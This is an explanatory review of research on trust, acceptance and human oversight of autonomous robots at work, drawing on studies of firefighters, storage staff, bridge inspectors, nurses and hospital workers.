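# Trust and acceptance of autonomous robots in the workplace: transparency, accountability and human oversight

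## What do trust, acceptance and autonomy mean for a robot at work?

Autonomous robots are machines that sense their surroundings and carry out physical tasks without a person steering every movement. Warehouses and factories already use them, and researchers have proposed them for work such as searching burning buildings and inspecting bridges. Psychologists, engineers and management scholars have studied for decades what makes people willing to depend on machines like these, starting with autopilots and industrial control systems. The terms they use are mostly ordinary words, such as trust, reliance, acceptance and autonomy. People often blur the meanings of these words in everyday speech, which causes a good deal of confusion about robots at work.

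A single case can show the difference between trust, acceptance and autonomy. A fire crew arrives at an office building full of smoke, and its service has offered it, say, fifty small robots that would spread through the floors, map them and mark where they detect heat or a person. Carrillo-Zapata, Milner and colleagues (2020), in *Mutual Shaping in Swarm Robotics*, described a scenario much like this to 23 fire and rescue staff in the UK and Spain. The staff explained that a crew first tries to find out whether the structure is safe, where the exits are, where the fire is and who is inside. The information crews receive is often wrong, and a reported hedge fire can turn out to be a building with people trapped in it. Crews already have thermal cameras, drones and sometimes a remotely operated ground robot, but all of these need a human operator.

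### One robot, a fleet and a swarm

A robot swarm consists of many robots that follow simple rules and interact only locally, with no central controller. Each of the fifty robots might move away from close neighbours, stay within radio range of at least one other robot, and stop and signal when its heat reading passes a threshold. No robot is programmed with a floor plan or the overall aim, yet the group spreads along the corridors and leaves a chain of radio links back to the door. Roboticists call this emergent behaviour, meaning group behaviour that arises from local interactions and is not specified in any single robot's rules.

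A single robot with better sensors could do the same search while a firefighter followed its camera, but the search would end if the robot fell down the stairs. A swarm of fifty could lose one robot and continue. In *Mixed Initiative Systems for Human-Swarm Interaction*, Hussein and Abbass (2018) list this robustness as an advantage of swarms, along with the ease of adding more robots.

A centrally controlled warehouse fleet may have hundreds of robots, but it isn't a swarm, because one computer holds the map and gives each robot a job and a route. The fleet depends on a working link to that computer, which may not be available in a burning building. But central control also gives a manager one place to look up what each robot was ordered to do. A swarm has no such place, which makes it harder to understand in use and to investigate afterwards.

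### Trust and what deserves it

Trust in a robot is a person's willingness to depend on it when they could lose something if it failed. Nobody needs to trust a swarm that maps an empty training tower, because nobody loses anything if it fails. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) also treats risk as central. It defines trust between people in organisations as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party's actions, in the expectation that the other party will do something important to the person trusting them, whether or not that person can monitor or control them.

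Trustworthiness is how far the robot, and the organisation behind it, deserves to be depended on. Mayer and colleagues traced people's judgements of it to ability (skill in a particular domain), benevolence (wanting to do good to the person who trusts, apart from any profit motive) and integrity (keeping to principles that person finds acceptable).

Ability applies to robots fairly easily, and it remains specific to a domain. A crew might trust the swarm to locate hot spots but not to judge whether a floor will bear weight. Integrity and benevolence fit less well. Mayer and colleagues limited their definition to parties that seem to act with volition, and a small robot with a heat sensor has no good or ill will toward anyone. Lee and See's 2004 review, *Trust in automation*, draws on earlier research on process control to replace the three terms with performance, process and purpose. Performance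 replaces ability and covers what the automation does and how reliably it has done it. Process replaces integrity and concerns whether the algorithms suit the situation, which a user can judge only by understanding something of how the automation works. Purpose replaces benevolence and concerns why the designers built the machine and whether the present use falls within what they intended.

For the fire crew, performance is the swarm's record in drills. Purpose depends on the people who bought it, because the fire service could buy the same product to find casualties sooner or to shrink the crew. Process is harder to grasp, since a firefighter could learn every rule in every robot and still not foresee how fifty of them will spread through a stairwell. This matters because, according to Lee and See, trust that rests on a single basis tends to be fragile. A crew that knows the swarm only by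 its good record may stop trusting it after one bad night.

Mayer and colleagues argue that trust takes more than predictability. A boss who always punishes the bearer of bad news is perfectly predictable, but nobody will risk telling him anything. Knowing a weakness in advance is more useful with machines. If a crew knows that its robots fail in steam, it can keep them out of the boiler room and depend on them elsewhere.

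Researchers also disagree about what kind of thing trust is. Mayer and colleagues treat it as a willingness, and so as something close to an intention. Lee and See treat it as an attitude, which comes one step earlier in the chain from beliefs to attitudes to intentions to behaviour. The difference matters in practice. A firefighter can have the same good opinion of the swarm at a bin-store fire and at a nursery fire, but be willing to depend on it only at the bin store because the risk is greater at the nursery.

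### Reliance and acceptance

Reliance means acting on the robot's output or leaving a task to it. Acceptance is willingness to have and use the robot at work. Both usually occur with trust and trustworthiness, but any of the four can occur without the others.

A robot can be trustworthy without being trusted, accepted or used. For example, a robot swarm may have found every dummy casualty in two hundred drills but stay in its crate because the crew has never seen it run and wants nothing to do with it.

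Suppose instead that the swarm performs poorly in thick smoke. A slick demonstration has convinced one firefighter that he could depend on it in a search, but he opposes having it in the station because he expects a colleague to lose her job, so he never uses it. He trusts it mistakenly, but neither accepts it nor relies on it. An officer on another watch thinks the robots are useless and argued against buying them. She has orders to search only the rooms they mark, and no one to spare for the others, so she relies on them without trusting or accepting them. A third crew is happy to carry the robots because they cost the station nothing and visitors like them. It sends them in and then searches every room by hand, as it always did, so it accepts the robots but neither trusts them nor relies on them.

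The officer's case is probably the most important for interpreting evidence from workplaces, where employees seldom choose their equipment. Mayer and colleagues noted that control mechanisms, or a lack of alternatives, can make people cooperate with someone they do not trust. Even if a usage log shows that every crew used the swarm at every fire, the crews might only have been obeying orders.

The firefighters whom Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues met preferred to leave decisions to a person. According to the 1995 account, this kind of control lowers the risk, so people need less trust to cooperate. A crew that keeps a veto may well accept the swarm and rely on it while trusting it very little. Anyone who reports that human control "increases trust" should therefore specify whether trust, acceptance or reliance increased.

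### Too much trust, too little, and the wrong kind of automation

Trust in a robot is calibrated when it matches how well the robot performs the task, so more trust is not always better. Lee and See call trust that exceeds a machine's capabilities overtrust, and trust that falls short of them distrust. They link overtrust to misuse and distrust to disuse, two kinds of failure that Parasuraman and Riley defined in 1997. Misuse is overreliance, which shows up as poor monitoring or biased decisions. Lee and See give the example of the cruise ship *Royal Majesty*, whose crew did not intervene when the automated navigation system malfunctioned. The ship drifted off course for 24 hours before it ran aground. Disuse is the neglect of automation that would have helped, and their example is paper mill operators who rejected automated controllers.

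Disuse can be a reasonable response to false alarms. Parasuraman and Riley found that false alarms commonly cause it, and that designers often bring them about by ignoring how rare the event they want to detect is. Suppose the office building has 100 rooms and one casualty, and the robots recognise a casualty 95% of the time but also raise an alarm in 5% of empty rooms. They will then mark about five empty rooms along with the one that holds a person, so only about one mark in six is right. A crew that has already run to five empty rooms may ignore the next mark, even if it is the right one. Stricter settings would cut the false alarms but miss more casualties.

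Parasuraman and Riley also describe abuse, in which designers and managers, rather than users, are responsible for automating a function without due regard for the effect on human performance. People are then left with whatever tasks the automation doesn't do. A fire service that disbands its search team and assigns one firefighter to watch a tablet might be an example. Abuse can promote misuse and disuse, so bad outcomes should not all be attributed to the user's attitude.

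Calibration can be more detailed than a single level of trust. Lee and See use "resolution" for how sharply trust distinguishes between levels of capability, and "specificity" for whether trust attaches to a particular function or moment. A crew whose trust was highly specific would depend on the swarm's heat readings while doubting its casualty marks, and would depend on both less once the sprinklers came on.

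Lee and See draw calibration as a diagonal on a chart of trust against capability, but the two axes share no unit, so nobody can say which level of trust matches a 95% detection rate. An observer can make a cruder check, which is whether the crew relies on the swarm where it does well and searches by hand where it does badly. Even this check doesn't account for the alternatives. If no human can enter the top floor, it may be right to send in robots that everyone knows are mediocre.

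### How much the robots do by themselves

Hussein and Abbass distinguish a robot swarm's level of automation, which is what it can do without human help, from its level of autonomy, which is how much freedom people give it. Giving a swarm more freedom than it can handle leads to overreliance, and giving it too little leaves some of its capability unused.

Autonomy also differs from one part of a job to another. *A model for types and levels of human interaction with automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides the work into four functions: acquiring information, analysing it, choosing what to do, and doing it. Designers can automate each to a different degree. The table applies this to one action in the building search, moving the swarm to another floor. Its rows correspond roughly to the four levels that Hussein and Abbass take from work on unmanned vehicles: manual operation,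 two forms of semi-autonomy, and full autonomy. Semi-autonomous robots do some tasks by themselves but remain subject to human input.

| Arrangement | Sensing | Analysis | Decision | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remote control | Robots send pictures and temperatures | Firefighter interprets them | Firefighter chooses the floor | Firefighter steers the robots |
| Semi-autonomy, human in the loop | Robots | Robots build a map and mark likely casualties | Robots propose a floor, officer approves or refuses | Robots move after approval |
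| Semi-autonomy, human on the loop | Robots | Robots | Robots choose, officer watches and can overrule | Robots move unless the officer intervenes |
| Full autonomy | Robots | Robots | Robots | Robots move without human input |

With a human in the loop, a person must decide or approve before the robot takes a given action. With a human on the loop, the robot acts while a person watches and can intervene. Human oversight covers both arrangements and the power to stop the system. Steps five and six of a ten-step scale of decision-making, which Sheridan and William Verplank drew up in 1978 and Parasuraman and colleagues adopted, mark the line between the two arrangements. At step five, the computer carries out its suggestion only if the human approves. At step six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead, so the swarm would be released even if a distracted officer never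 responded.

The phrase "a human in the loop" is therefore vague unless someone specifies which action the human approves. Nobody could approve every turn of fifty robots, and there would be little point in trying. Hussein and Abbass report a study of simulated foraging missions in which even simple autonomous swarms did better than human operators who controlled the robots' low-level actions, although humans adapted better to unstructured environments. A fire service might sensibly let the swarm control each robot's movements, put an officer on the loop for the choice of floor, and keep an officer in the loop for the decision to send people in.

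### Measuring trust

Most researchers measure trust with questionnaires. Kristin Schaefer's Trust Perception Scale-HRI (human-robot interaction) has 40 items and a 14-item short form. Respondents estimate what percentage of the time a robot will, for instance, act consistently or malfunction. George Charalambous and colleagues made a ten-item scale for people who work beside an industrial robot arm, with questions about the robot's motion, the reliability of its gripper and the worker's sense of safety. Neither scale suits a robot swarm very well, because a firefighter must decide before answering whether "the robot" means one unit, which may fail often and harmlessly, or the whole group.

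A trust questionnaire can also measure things other than competence. In *Trust in Autonomous Human-Robot Collaboration*, Heron and Lau (2026) had people solve puzzles with a small talking robot and then complete a 21-item trust questionnaire. One version of the robot spoke only when asked, apart from brief check-ins after long silences. The other, responsive version offered encouragement and help when it inferred that the person was struggling. Where communication with the robot worked, people rated the responsive version significantly higher on trust, though overall task accuracy did not reliably differ. This was a small pilot without full random assignment, and it may have had too few participants to show a difference in accuracy. A robot that helps people may also deserve a higher rating for that alone.

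Researchers can instead observe whether people follow the robot's advice, how often they check it and when they take over. This suits a live mission better because, as Hussein and Abbass observe, a survey would interrupt it. But behaviour can also reflect things other than trust. Gul, Turner and Fuentes (2025), in *Conventions and research challenges in considering trust with socially assistive robots*, mention an experiment in which participants followed a robot's instructions partly because they were enthusiastic about taking part in science and saw the robot as an extension of the researchers. Conversely, Lee and See note that operators who trust the automation may leave it off because they have no time to switch it on or because the effort outweighs the benefit. For example, a firefighter who can see a casualty won't stop to unpack robots, even if she trusts them.

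General attitudes predict behaviour even less well. Lee and See describe a 1993 experiment by Singh, Molloy and Parasuraman, who scored people on a scale of complacency towards automation. When the automation's reliability stayed constant, people with high complacency scores detected 53.4% of its failures and the others 18.7%, the opposite of what the scale's name implies. Lee and See tentatively suggest that trusting people may be better at adjusting their trust to the machine they are using.

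Gul and colleagues reviewed studies of care robots for older adults and found that most took place in laboratories and used self-report. They argue for combining subjective and objective measures. For the fire crew, this would mean asking the firefighters what they think of the swarm and recording which rooms they search again after the robots have cleared them. To tell whether the firefighters' trust is calibrated, someone would also have to count how often the robots were wrong about those rooms.

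## What did professional users say when they were asked about robot swarms?

For their 2020 study, Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues described robot swarms to 37 people and asked what they thought, without giving them a swarm to try out. The participants were 23 staff of three fire and rescue services, eight people who store and sort goods, and six engineers and inspectors who look after bridges. As far as the researchers knew, nobody had asked workers for their opinions of robot swarms before. Earlier experiments had looked at people's bodily and emotional responses, and in one, larger groups of robots provoked a stronger response.

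Participants in the study didn't have to depend on a robot, so they had nothing to lose. When they said they would trust a swarm, they were predicting how they would feel about robots they had only heard about.

### Mutual shaping

The researchers used mutual shaping, a method in which users and developers inform each other while the technology can still change. Šabanović (2010) proposed it in *Robots in society, society in robots* as a framework for designing social robots, after interviewing 40 robotics researchers in Japan and the US. She found that the prevailing view in the field was that engineers develop robots and society then accepts them and adapts. She objected that designers make social choices from the start, whether they notice or not, and that users who are brought in only for the final evaluation arrive after those choices have been made. She wanted users to join early so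 that robots would be "socially robust, rather than merely acceptable".

Winkle, Caleb-Solly and colleagues (2019), in *Mutual Shaping in the Design of Socially Assistive Robots*, turned this idea into a three-part session and tried it with 19 therapists. The therapists first discussed their work and their initial ideas about robots. They then heard a talk about the project and watched a humanoid robot called Pepper coach someone through doing a wrist exercise and making a microwave meal. Finally, they discussed robots again. The order matters because the therapists start as the experts, and the researchers hear their opinions before influencing them.

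Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues kept this order but replaced the live robot with a description. Participants first explained their tasks, tools and difficulties. The researchers then introduced swarm robotics and described some imaginary but possible uses. For the fire services, swarms would collect information in a burning building, mark exit routes or relay radio messages, and put out fires in buildings and forests. The session ended with a discussion of trust, acceptance, autonomy and whether a swarm would be better than a single robot.

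The people describing the swarms also wanted them to succeed. According to the University of Bristol's *Case study*, Daniel Carrillo-Zapata was already programming swarms of tiny robots to explore burning buildings when he realised he needed to talk to the people his research would affect most. One co-author worked for Toshiba, which helped to fund the storage interviews. The information sheet for those interviews explained swarm robotics and its benefits, but the researchers don't mention that it listed any drawbacks. The answers still have value, but they were probably more favourable than they would have been if, say, a trade union had described the same robots.

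### What the fire crews wanted and what they refused

The researchers held one focus group with each of three fire services. The groups had 23 participants in total, not all of whom enter burning buildings. Six came from one UK service, and their jobs included IT, media communication, risk intelligence and piloting drones. Four firefighters came from another UK service, and thirteen took part at a station in Spain.

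The firefighters said they deal with fires quickly once they have found them, so they mostly wanted robots to provide information. Robots could map a house and come back, locate casualties, or search something large, such as a ship. They could also act as relays in the many places where radio reception is poor. Heat stress sometimes leaves firefighters confused or lost, and participants liked the idea of robots that would find the way out and light it up. They also suggested several physical tasks. Drones might use their propellers to push smoke out of a building, which crews currently do with fans and call tactical ventilation. Robots might fight fires on floors that ladders can't reach, or rescue people from cliffs and water.

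Over half of the participants ticked each information-gathering task on a questionnaire of possible tasks, while far fewer ticked clearing the way, rescuing victims or extinguishing fires. Extinguishing fires was the only task that lost support during the session. Yet participants were enthusiastic about robots that fight fires in tall buildings. They may have objected less to robots acting where no firefighter could go, but the researchers did not explore this.

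Participants gave an example of what could go wrong if robots made their own decisions. A robot might open a window, changing the air flow and letting oxygen reach the fire, which would then behave differently from what the crew expected. Yet the same participants welcomed drones for tactical ventilation, which also changes the air flow. They seem to have accepted robots doing this as long as a firefighter had made the decision.

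One participant called fully autonomous firefighting a corporate risk that the service would not accept. The participant imagined the headline "Firefighters sit outside and do nothing while robots sacrifice and get it wrong", and thought a thousand successes would not make up for the robots losing a building or a life.

### What changed during the fire sessions

The fire staff answered the same questions at the start and end of each session. At the start, 18 of the 23 said they were very or extremely likely to accept help from robots in their job, and 22 said so at the end. The number who thought many robots would be most useful rose from 3 to 10, while the number who preferred a few fell from 13 to 9. By the end, 20 people rated robots as very or extremely useful for the work, and 16 wanted fire services to take part in research from the beginning.

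Fifteen people chose semi-autonomy at the end. It had also been the most popular choice at the start, and the sessions mainly reduced support for robots under full human control. The researchers equate semi-autonomy with a human in the loop, but the term could also mean a human on the loop, and the tick-box answers don't show which the 15 had in mind. In discussion, the participants leaned towards having a person take responsibility for each action at an incident.

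The rise in acceptance is a net change of four people. If four people change their minds at random, all four will move in the same direction one time in eight, so this result could easily be luck. The net change towards "many" robots is seven people, and the same calculation gives one chance in 64, so something in the sessions probably caused that change. But "many robots" could mean a centrally controlled fleet rather than a swarm, although several participants mentioned redundancy.

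The study had no control group, so it is unclear what in the sessions improved participants' opinions. Participants may have learned something that justified a better opinion, or they may have responded to the attention or to the obvious hopes of the people running the sessions. Winkle and colleagues had seen a similar change among therapists, whose answers became significantly more favourable on six of seven statements about robots. They acknowledged that the robot's novelty might have contributed, but doubted that it explained the whole change. They also warned that people who stay involved in a project for long may start answering to please the researchers. Both teams handed out the second questionnaire at the end of the session, so neither knows whether the change lasted.

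Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues count the increase in acceptance as a success for mutual shaping. This is a slightly odd way to judge the method, because Šabanović proposed it as an alternative to treating users as people who need to be persuaded to accept the technology. A better test is whether the developers also changed their plans, and there is some evidence that they did. Milner, who ran the storage interviews, says in *Swarm performance indicators and algorithms for logistics use cases* that they informed the design of her later algorithms for storing and retrieving goods.

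### The fire crews' conditions for trust

The fire staff described what they would need before they could trust a swarm. Crews must be able to learn, deploy and maintain the robots quickly, with little training and few checks, because they have no time to spare. The robots must keep firefighters safe and stay out of the way of both firefighters and casualties. They should provide clear, relevant summaries instead of all the raw data. They must work when a crew sends them in, and their information must be accurate because the crew will base decisions on it. They must also store timestamped data for the service's internal investigations. An event recorder, which is a protected log of a robot's inputs, decisions and actions, does this.

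Some of these conditions conflict. A crew in a smoky corridor wants very little information, while an investigator wants all of it afterwards. A designer can satisfy both by storing all the information but showing the crew very little of it. The conflict over the number of robots is harder to resolve. Extra robots add the redundancy that participants liked, but they also add obstacles on the stairs and batteries to charge. Most participants still preferred a swarm, and left it to the developers to keep the robots out of the way. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues conclude that any job a person does on a swarm, such as setting it up, should take the same effort however many robots it has, which would be hard to achieve at a fire station with fifty robots.

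The crews had little tolerance for unreliable robots. One participant said of a robot system that "the first time it fails that's it, you've lost the cause in there". The same participant expected a system to be a lot easier to put to use once it got past these cultural barriers.

### Storage: who would trust the swarm and why

The researchers emailed 25 people who store or handle goods and interviewed eight, in person or by phone. They took handwritten notes and used no pictures. They described a system that would sort any stock that staff put into it and bring items back on request, but did not explain how the robots would do this.

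| Use case | Answer on trust | Reason or condition |
|---|---|---|
| Food bank | Yes | No condition |
| Supermarket | Yes | Stock gets damaged already |
| Charity shop | Yes, for sorting and handling | A person must supervise pricing |
| Museum | Yes, if proven safe | A robot might hit an item in the collection |
| Space industry | Yes, if risk can be eliminated | Interviewees disagreed about whether it can |
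| Industrial warehouse | Only after it passes safety regulations | No such regulations existed |
| Large retailer | No | Staff would not always know where everything was and why |

Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues conclude from these answers that the system would be trusted in six of seven use cases, in four of them with conditions. (Their description of the method lists only six use cases, but the results cover seven.) This summary sounds more favourable than the answers themselves. One of the two space representatives thought swarms too unpredictable ever to be acceptable in space, but the space industry is counted among the six. The warehouse interviewee wanted the system to work but would find it hard to trust until it had passed regulations that did not yet exist. Two of the eight interviewees spoke for the space industry, so each of the other use cases apparently rests on one person's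 answers.

The supermarket employee's reasoning is probably the most sensible in the study. Staff there stack goods on top of each other, and the items at the bottom often get damaged. The employee thought a swarm would reduce the damage even if it made some mistakes, and was therefore willing to trust it. Employees also didn't check deliveries against the list, so the computer sometimes counted goods that had never arrived. The employee was comparing the swarm with this stockroom, not with an ideal one. The same comparison is riskier for a firefighter, because a robot's mistake could kill someone rather than damage groceries.

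The large retailer had a far better system to compare a swarm with. Its robots already scanned every item, and a central computer kept an up-to-date record of where everything was. Because the warehouse stored goods three rows deep, the robots rearranged them constantly, even overnight, so nothing stayed blocked for long. A robot that broke down could cut off access to part of the stock, but staff could find out where any item was and why it was there. The retailer's interviewee did not believe that a swarm would allow this, disliked not knowing where a swarm's information and behaviour came from, and feared that lost information could cause a disastrous fault.

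This objection is well founded, since moving from a fleet to a swarm would mean giving up the central record. Another of the retailer's objections was weaker, because the interviewee assumed that a swarm would perform badly at first while it learned, and the researchers had not described any such learning stage. Similarly, the supermarket employee worried that drones would get in the way, although nobody had mentioned drones.

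Both cases show that when people are asked about a machine they can't see, they fill in the missing details themselves. Researchers avoid some of this problem when they have a working swarm to show. *Towards understanding the impact of swarm motion on human trust* describes an experiment in which 20 people used an automated cloakroom run by a swarm, which moved either in a grid-like pattern or more organically. The paper attributes their trust mainly to the swarm's performance and reliability, not to how it moved.

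Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues attribute the difference between the storage users to how much stock they hold. The retailer and the museum each keep vast numbers of items in one place and can't risk losing track of them, while users with less stock were more willing to experiment. Stock size may be the reason, but the retailer, unlike the food bank, also already had robots that did most of what the swarm offered, and seven use cases are too few to show which difference mattered more.

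Even users who liked the idea had practical worries. Users in four of the seven use cases raised safety concerns, and the museum mentioned battery fires and tripping over robots. The museum and the food bank doubted that their staff or volunteers could work with the technology. The museum still catalogued over a million pieces with pen and paper, partly because its managers feared that a computer fault would lose the data.

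### Bridges: too much data and no hammer

The researchers contacted four companies in the UK bridge inspection industry, and two replied. Of the six participants, one group specialised in reaching difficult parts of structures, mostly railway bridges, and the other managed inspections of small and medium-sized road bridges for a local authority. Inspectors survey the accessible parts of a bridge every two years, mostly by eye, and examine every part at close range every six years. The close inspections often require ropes or scaffolding, which are slow and expensive, and inspectors can work on railway bridges only for short periods between trains.

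The researchers described one swarm that would take many pictures inside enclosed spaces to build a 3D model, and another that would move over the outside of a bridge and signal damage. Participants saw uses for both. A swarm could sweep a large structure and mark suspected defects on a model, so that the rope teams would know where to go. It could also check a culvert for collapsed sections or dangerous gas before people entered. Inspectors already sent cameras on tracks into culverts, but these were very expensive, and losing one small robot from a swarm would cost much less.

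But the participants did not think that the robots could carry out the inspection itself. Inspectors touch the structure and tap it with a hammer. A hollow sound can mean that a layer of concrete has separated beneath the surface (delamination). On steel, they need to find out how far the paint has flaked. A picture may show a defect but often not how serious it is. One participant added that inspectors learn to read pictures by doing the hands-on work, so a company that automated the whole process might lose the people who could interpret its results.

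A single pass over the bridge also wouldn't show whether a defect has changed, which is what inspectors most want to know. A crack that has looked the same for years is less worrying than one that has just grown. Detecting a change requires a record of the bridge's earlier condition, which participants didn't think the robots would have.

Many participants expected the damage-detecting swarm to flag far too many possible defects. They had already spent tedious hours going through robot footage and large collections of images, and they feared they would not have the resources to check every suspected defect during an inspection. Firefighters who run to one empty room after another have the same problem, but inspectors also have to write a report. Some participants preferred to have the swarm's results added to a 3D model, so that nobody would need to check them on the spot. The local authority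 group thought a detailed model would cost too much for most of its bridges, where a few photographs from the ground were enough.

Participants also insisted on retrieving every robot, so as not to contaminate natural habitats. The robots would have no tether to pull them out with, and they might get stuck, fall into traffic or hit a high-voltage cable. A swarm's owner may be able to afford losing a few robots, but the loss may still be unacceptable to whoever is responsible for the river underneath.

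The bridge participants never brought up transparency or accountability. Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues suggest this was because the robots in the scenarios only collected data and made no important decisions that would need explaining. That is plausible, but the researchers also hadn't asked this group directly what would make them trust a swarm. They inferred a lack of trust from the concerns participants raised. Their recommendation of transparency and accountability for swarms in general therefore relies on the firefighters and a few of the storage users. The inspectors did want dated records, similar to the firefighters' timestamped data, because nobody can tell whether a crack has grown without them. But they wanted the records to assess the bridge, not to find out what the robots had done.

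### The art of the profession

Carrillo-Zapata and colleagues call the parts of a job that people do not want to automate "the art of the profession". These are mostly judgements that depend on experience. Firefighters included putting out fires, because so many factors are involved. Staff at the charity shop included pricing, for which they consider trends, brands and quality, though one of them admitted that the price is often just a feeling about what something is worth. Museum staff doubted that robots could describe the collection in enough detail, and the bridge inspectors wanted to assess the severity of defects themselves.

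The researchers advise developers to ask users which parts these are before deciding what to automate. This takes little effort and can produce a workable division of labour. The charity shop, for instance, was happy for robots to sort the donations while people checked and priced them.

However, the idea treats two different objections as one. Some people think a robot can't do a task well enough, and others would rather a person did it regardless. Most of the comments in the study are about what robots can't do. The charity shop interviewee might well change their mind after seeing a robot price a hundred coats as well as the staff do. The bridge inspector who worried about losing skills would have more reason to worry if robots inspected bridges perfectly, because inspectors would then get even less practice.

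People may also find it easier to say that a robot can't do their job than to say that they are afraid of losing it. The firefighters said without prompting that they did not expect robots to replace them, but the researchers did not ask any participants directly about job losses. They also do not report asking whether people would still want to do these tasks themselves if a robot could do them equally well.

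## Do other professions, and people who have worked with the robots, ask for the same things?

The people who gave their views on robot swarms in 2020 had only heard about them. In autumn 2022, by contrast, the volunteer fire departments in the Swiss towns of Altdorf and Silenen each ran an exercise with two drones that appeared to fly themselves. *Firefighters' Perceptions on Collaboration and Interaction with Autonomous Drones* (Li, Katsiuba and colleagues, 2024) describes what the crews thought of the drones.

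### Firefighters who worked with drones

One exercise used a smoke machine to simulate a fire in a building, and the other simulated a forest fire. A larger drone flew overhead with a spotlight and a loudspeaker, while a smaller one searched for victims inside the building or among the trees. A firefighter in the new role of drone officer stood beside the commander with a tablet, watched the video and passed on what seemed important. The exercises involved 67 firefighters, six people who played victims and 22 who played bystanders. Afterwards the researchers held 50 interviews, 25 of them with members of the fire service.

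A hidden operator controlled the drones in the Swiss exercises, so they were not really autonomous. Roboticists call this the Wizard of Oz method. Maure and Bruno (2025), in *Autonomy in socially assistive robotics*, report that many researchers think such experiments involve no real human-robot interaction, because one person is dealing with another through a machine. The exercises are therefore good evidence of how a crew copes with information from drones, but weaker evidence of whether a crew would trust drones that make their own decisions, since those might do worse than a human pilot.

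Participants most often praised the time the drones saved. The drones reached the scene five to ten minutes before the crews, so a commander could start assigning tasks while still on the way. A professional crew waiting at its station would presumably gain less than volunteers coming from home. Nobody objected to the spotlight, which stayed over a victim until the rescuers arrived. The loudspeaker caused more trouble. When the drone told people to go along a fence, two groups were standing near it, and one bystander pointed out that they could have walked toward each other.

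The fire staff in the 2020 study predicted that crews would want summaries instead of raw data, and the Swiss exercises supported this prediction. The drone officer at the building fire needed to pick out crucial messages quickly under pressure and look at them again later. Before the forest exercise, Li and colleagues added a priority list to the display and a pop-up message for each victim the drone detected. Firefighters at that exercise liked the pop-up, but only one person per exercise used the tablet, and the researchers don't claim to have solved the problem.

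The commander at the building fire suggested adding a permanent team member to handle the drones' video and messages, and a smart helmet that would show thermal images directly to firefighters before they went in. The helmet would relieve the commander, but it might pass the overload to a firefighter in a smoky corridor, who has even less attention to spare.

The Swiss crews differed more from the 2020 participants on training. The 2020 participants wanted robots that crews could learn to use quickly, while the Swiss commander said he would never take a drone on a real mission without having practised with it about ten times, just as his crew practises with its other machines. Having just tried to manage a fire with an unfamiliar machine may have made him want more practice, but Li and colleagues don't report measuring the crews' opinions before the exercise.

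Some firefighters also worried about relying too much on the drones, a concern that was not among the conditions for trust in 2020. One imagined colleagues saying that "the drone went looking and it didn't find anything. It's fine", and not looking again themselves. Parasuraman and Riley call this misuse, and it becomes more likely as the drones get better. Several firefighters wanted to combine the drones' reports with information they could check themselves.

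Many participants preferred semi-autonomous drones that would suggest options and leave the decision to a firefighter, much as most of the 2020 participants had. Many firefighters doubted that a machine should make critical decisions, because it lacks empathy, but more senior ones tended to see the advantages of a machine that weighs many factors quickly and might make fewer mistakes than a person. This may be because commanders imagine the drone advising them, while firefighters imagine it giving them orders.

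Li and colleagues expect drones to take over much of the scouting, with firefighters increasingly supervising them and making more decisions remotely or before they arrive. In the exercises, however, using drones added a job and didn't remove any. One of the drone officers pointed out that thermal imaging needs an operator who can interpret the picture, and the commanders wanted someone who understood both drones and firefighting. A fire service that buys drones to reduce staffing may at first need one more well-qualified person at every incident.

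The bystanders had a different problem with trust. They were willing to trust the fire service but were unsure whether the drone represented it, so they suggested identifying it with blue lights or fire service symbols.

### Nurses before the robots arrive

Nurses face a similar choice about which tasks to hand over, but their work also involves touching and comforting people. *Inpatient Nurses' Anticipatory Perspectives on Assistive Robots* (Tan, Chan and Taye, 2026) reports interviews with 16 nurses at a public hospital in Singapore, conducted between October 2023 and June 2024. The hospital had tried robots for delivering supplies and showing patients information, but none of the nurses had used one regularly, so they mostly described what they expected.

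The nurses expected robots to help with lifting and turning patients, moving them around the hospital and fetching water. Their conditions were similar to those of the fire crews. They wanted reliable robots, quick technical help when something broke, and small trials before wider use. One said that nurses must know how to override a robot and take over, and another said she would still have to check the robot because patients' safety was at stake. They also wanted training during working hours, because a course on top of a full shift would add to the workload the robots were supposed to reduce.

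Some of the nurses' objections would remain even if the robots worked well. One thought a robot could never replace therapeutic touch. Another found the idea of a robot counselling a patient "a bit weird". She seems to have meant that a patient in distress should have a person there, however capable the robot is. The 2020 participants, by contrast, had mostly doubted the robots' ability.

One nurse said that a very expensive robot that did very little would not be sustainable. Others saw a benefit for the hospital, because a lighter workload might persuade more nurses to stay. But one nurse hoped not to rely on robots completely, because they would then take over the nurses' role.

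Tan and colleagues conclude that trust depends on how a hospital governs its robots as well as on the attitudes of individual nurses. For example, the hospital has to decide who maintains the robots and what happens when they are out of service. This seems right, but the researchers interviewed a narrow group. All 16 nurses were women aged 21 to 32, with less than three years of experience on average, and the researchers note that this may have shaped the nurses' concerns.

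### Hospital staff who already use robots

Other hospitals have used robots for years, mostly to carry things or handle medicines. Rasmussen, Schneider-Kamp and colleagues (2024), in *New colleague or gimmick hurdle?*, reviewed 40 publications about hospital employees and robots. They sorted the findings into seven kinds of barrier and seven of facilitator (things that help), and rated their confidence in each finding.

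Staff generally became more favourable towards the robots with experience. In nine of the publications, early scepticism or neglect decreased once people knew the robot, and Rasmussen and colleagues have high confidence in this finding. Two of the nine suggest that this change takes time, as satisfaction grew over a longer period in both. Lloyd and Payne (2022) interviewed service staff in Norway and the UK, and Summerfield and colleagues (2011) studied robots that delivered medicines to intensive care units in the US.

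However, Rasmussen and colleagues have equally high confidence in a finding from five publications that robots increased workload and errors. One of the five, by Liang and colleagues (2020), was about the *potential* use of robots on children's wards, so it presumably reports what nurses feared rather than what they experienced. The other evidence is harder to dismiss. A worker at a Danish hospital told Tornbjerg and colleagues (2021) that the robots did not do as they were told, and concluded, "If I want something done, I will do it myself".

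Both findings can be true, because robots and hospitals differ. Studies of long-term use may also have some selection bias, because they won't include a hospital that gives up on a bad robot after six months, and an employee who avoids the robot has little to say about working with it. So long-term users' growing satisfaction doesn't mean that anyone would come to like any robot given enough time.

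Usefulness came up more often than any other theme, in 19 of the 40 publications. Staff in four of them would put up with some inconvenience if the robot was useful enough. They were more forgiving than the fire service participant who thought a single failure would lose the crew's support. But a person in a burning building can't wait a few minutes, as most hospital deliveries can.

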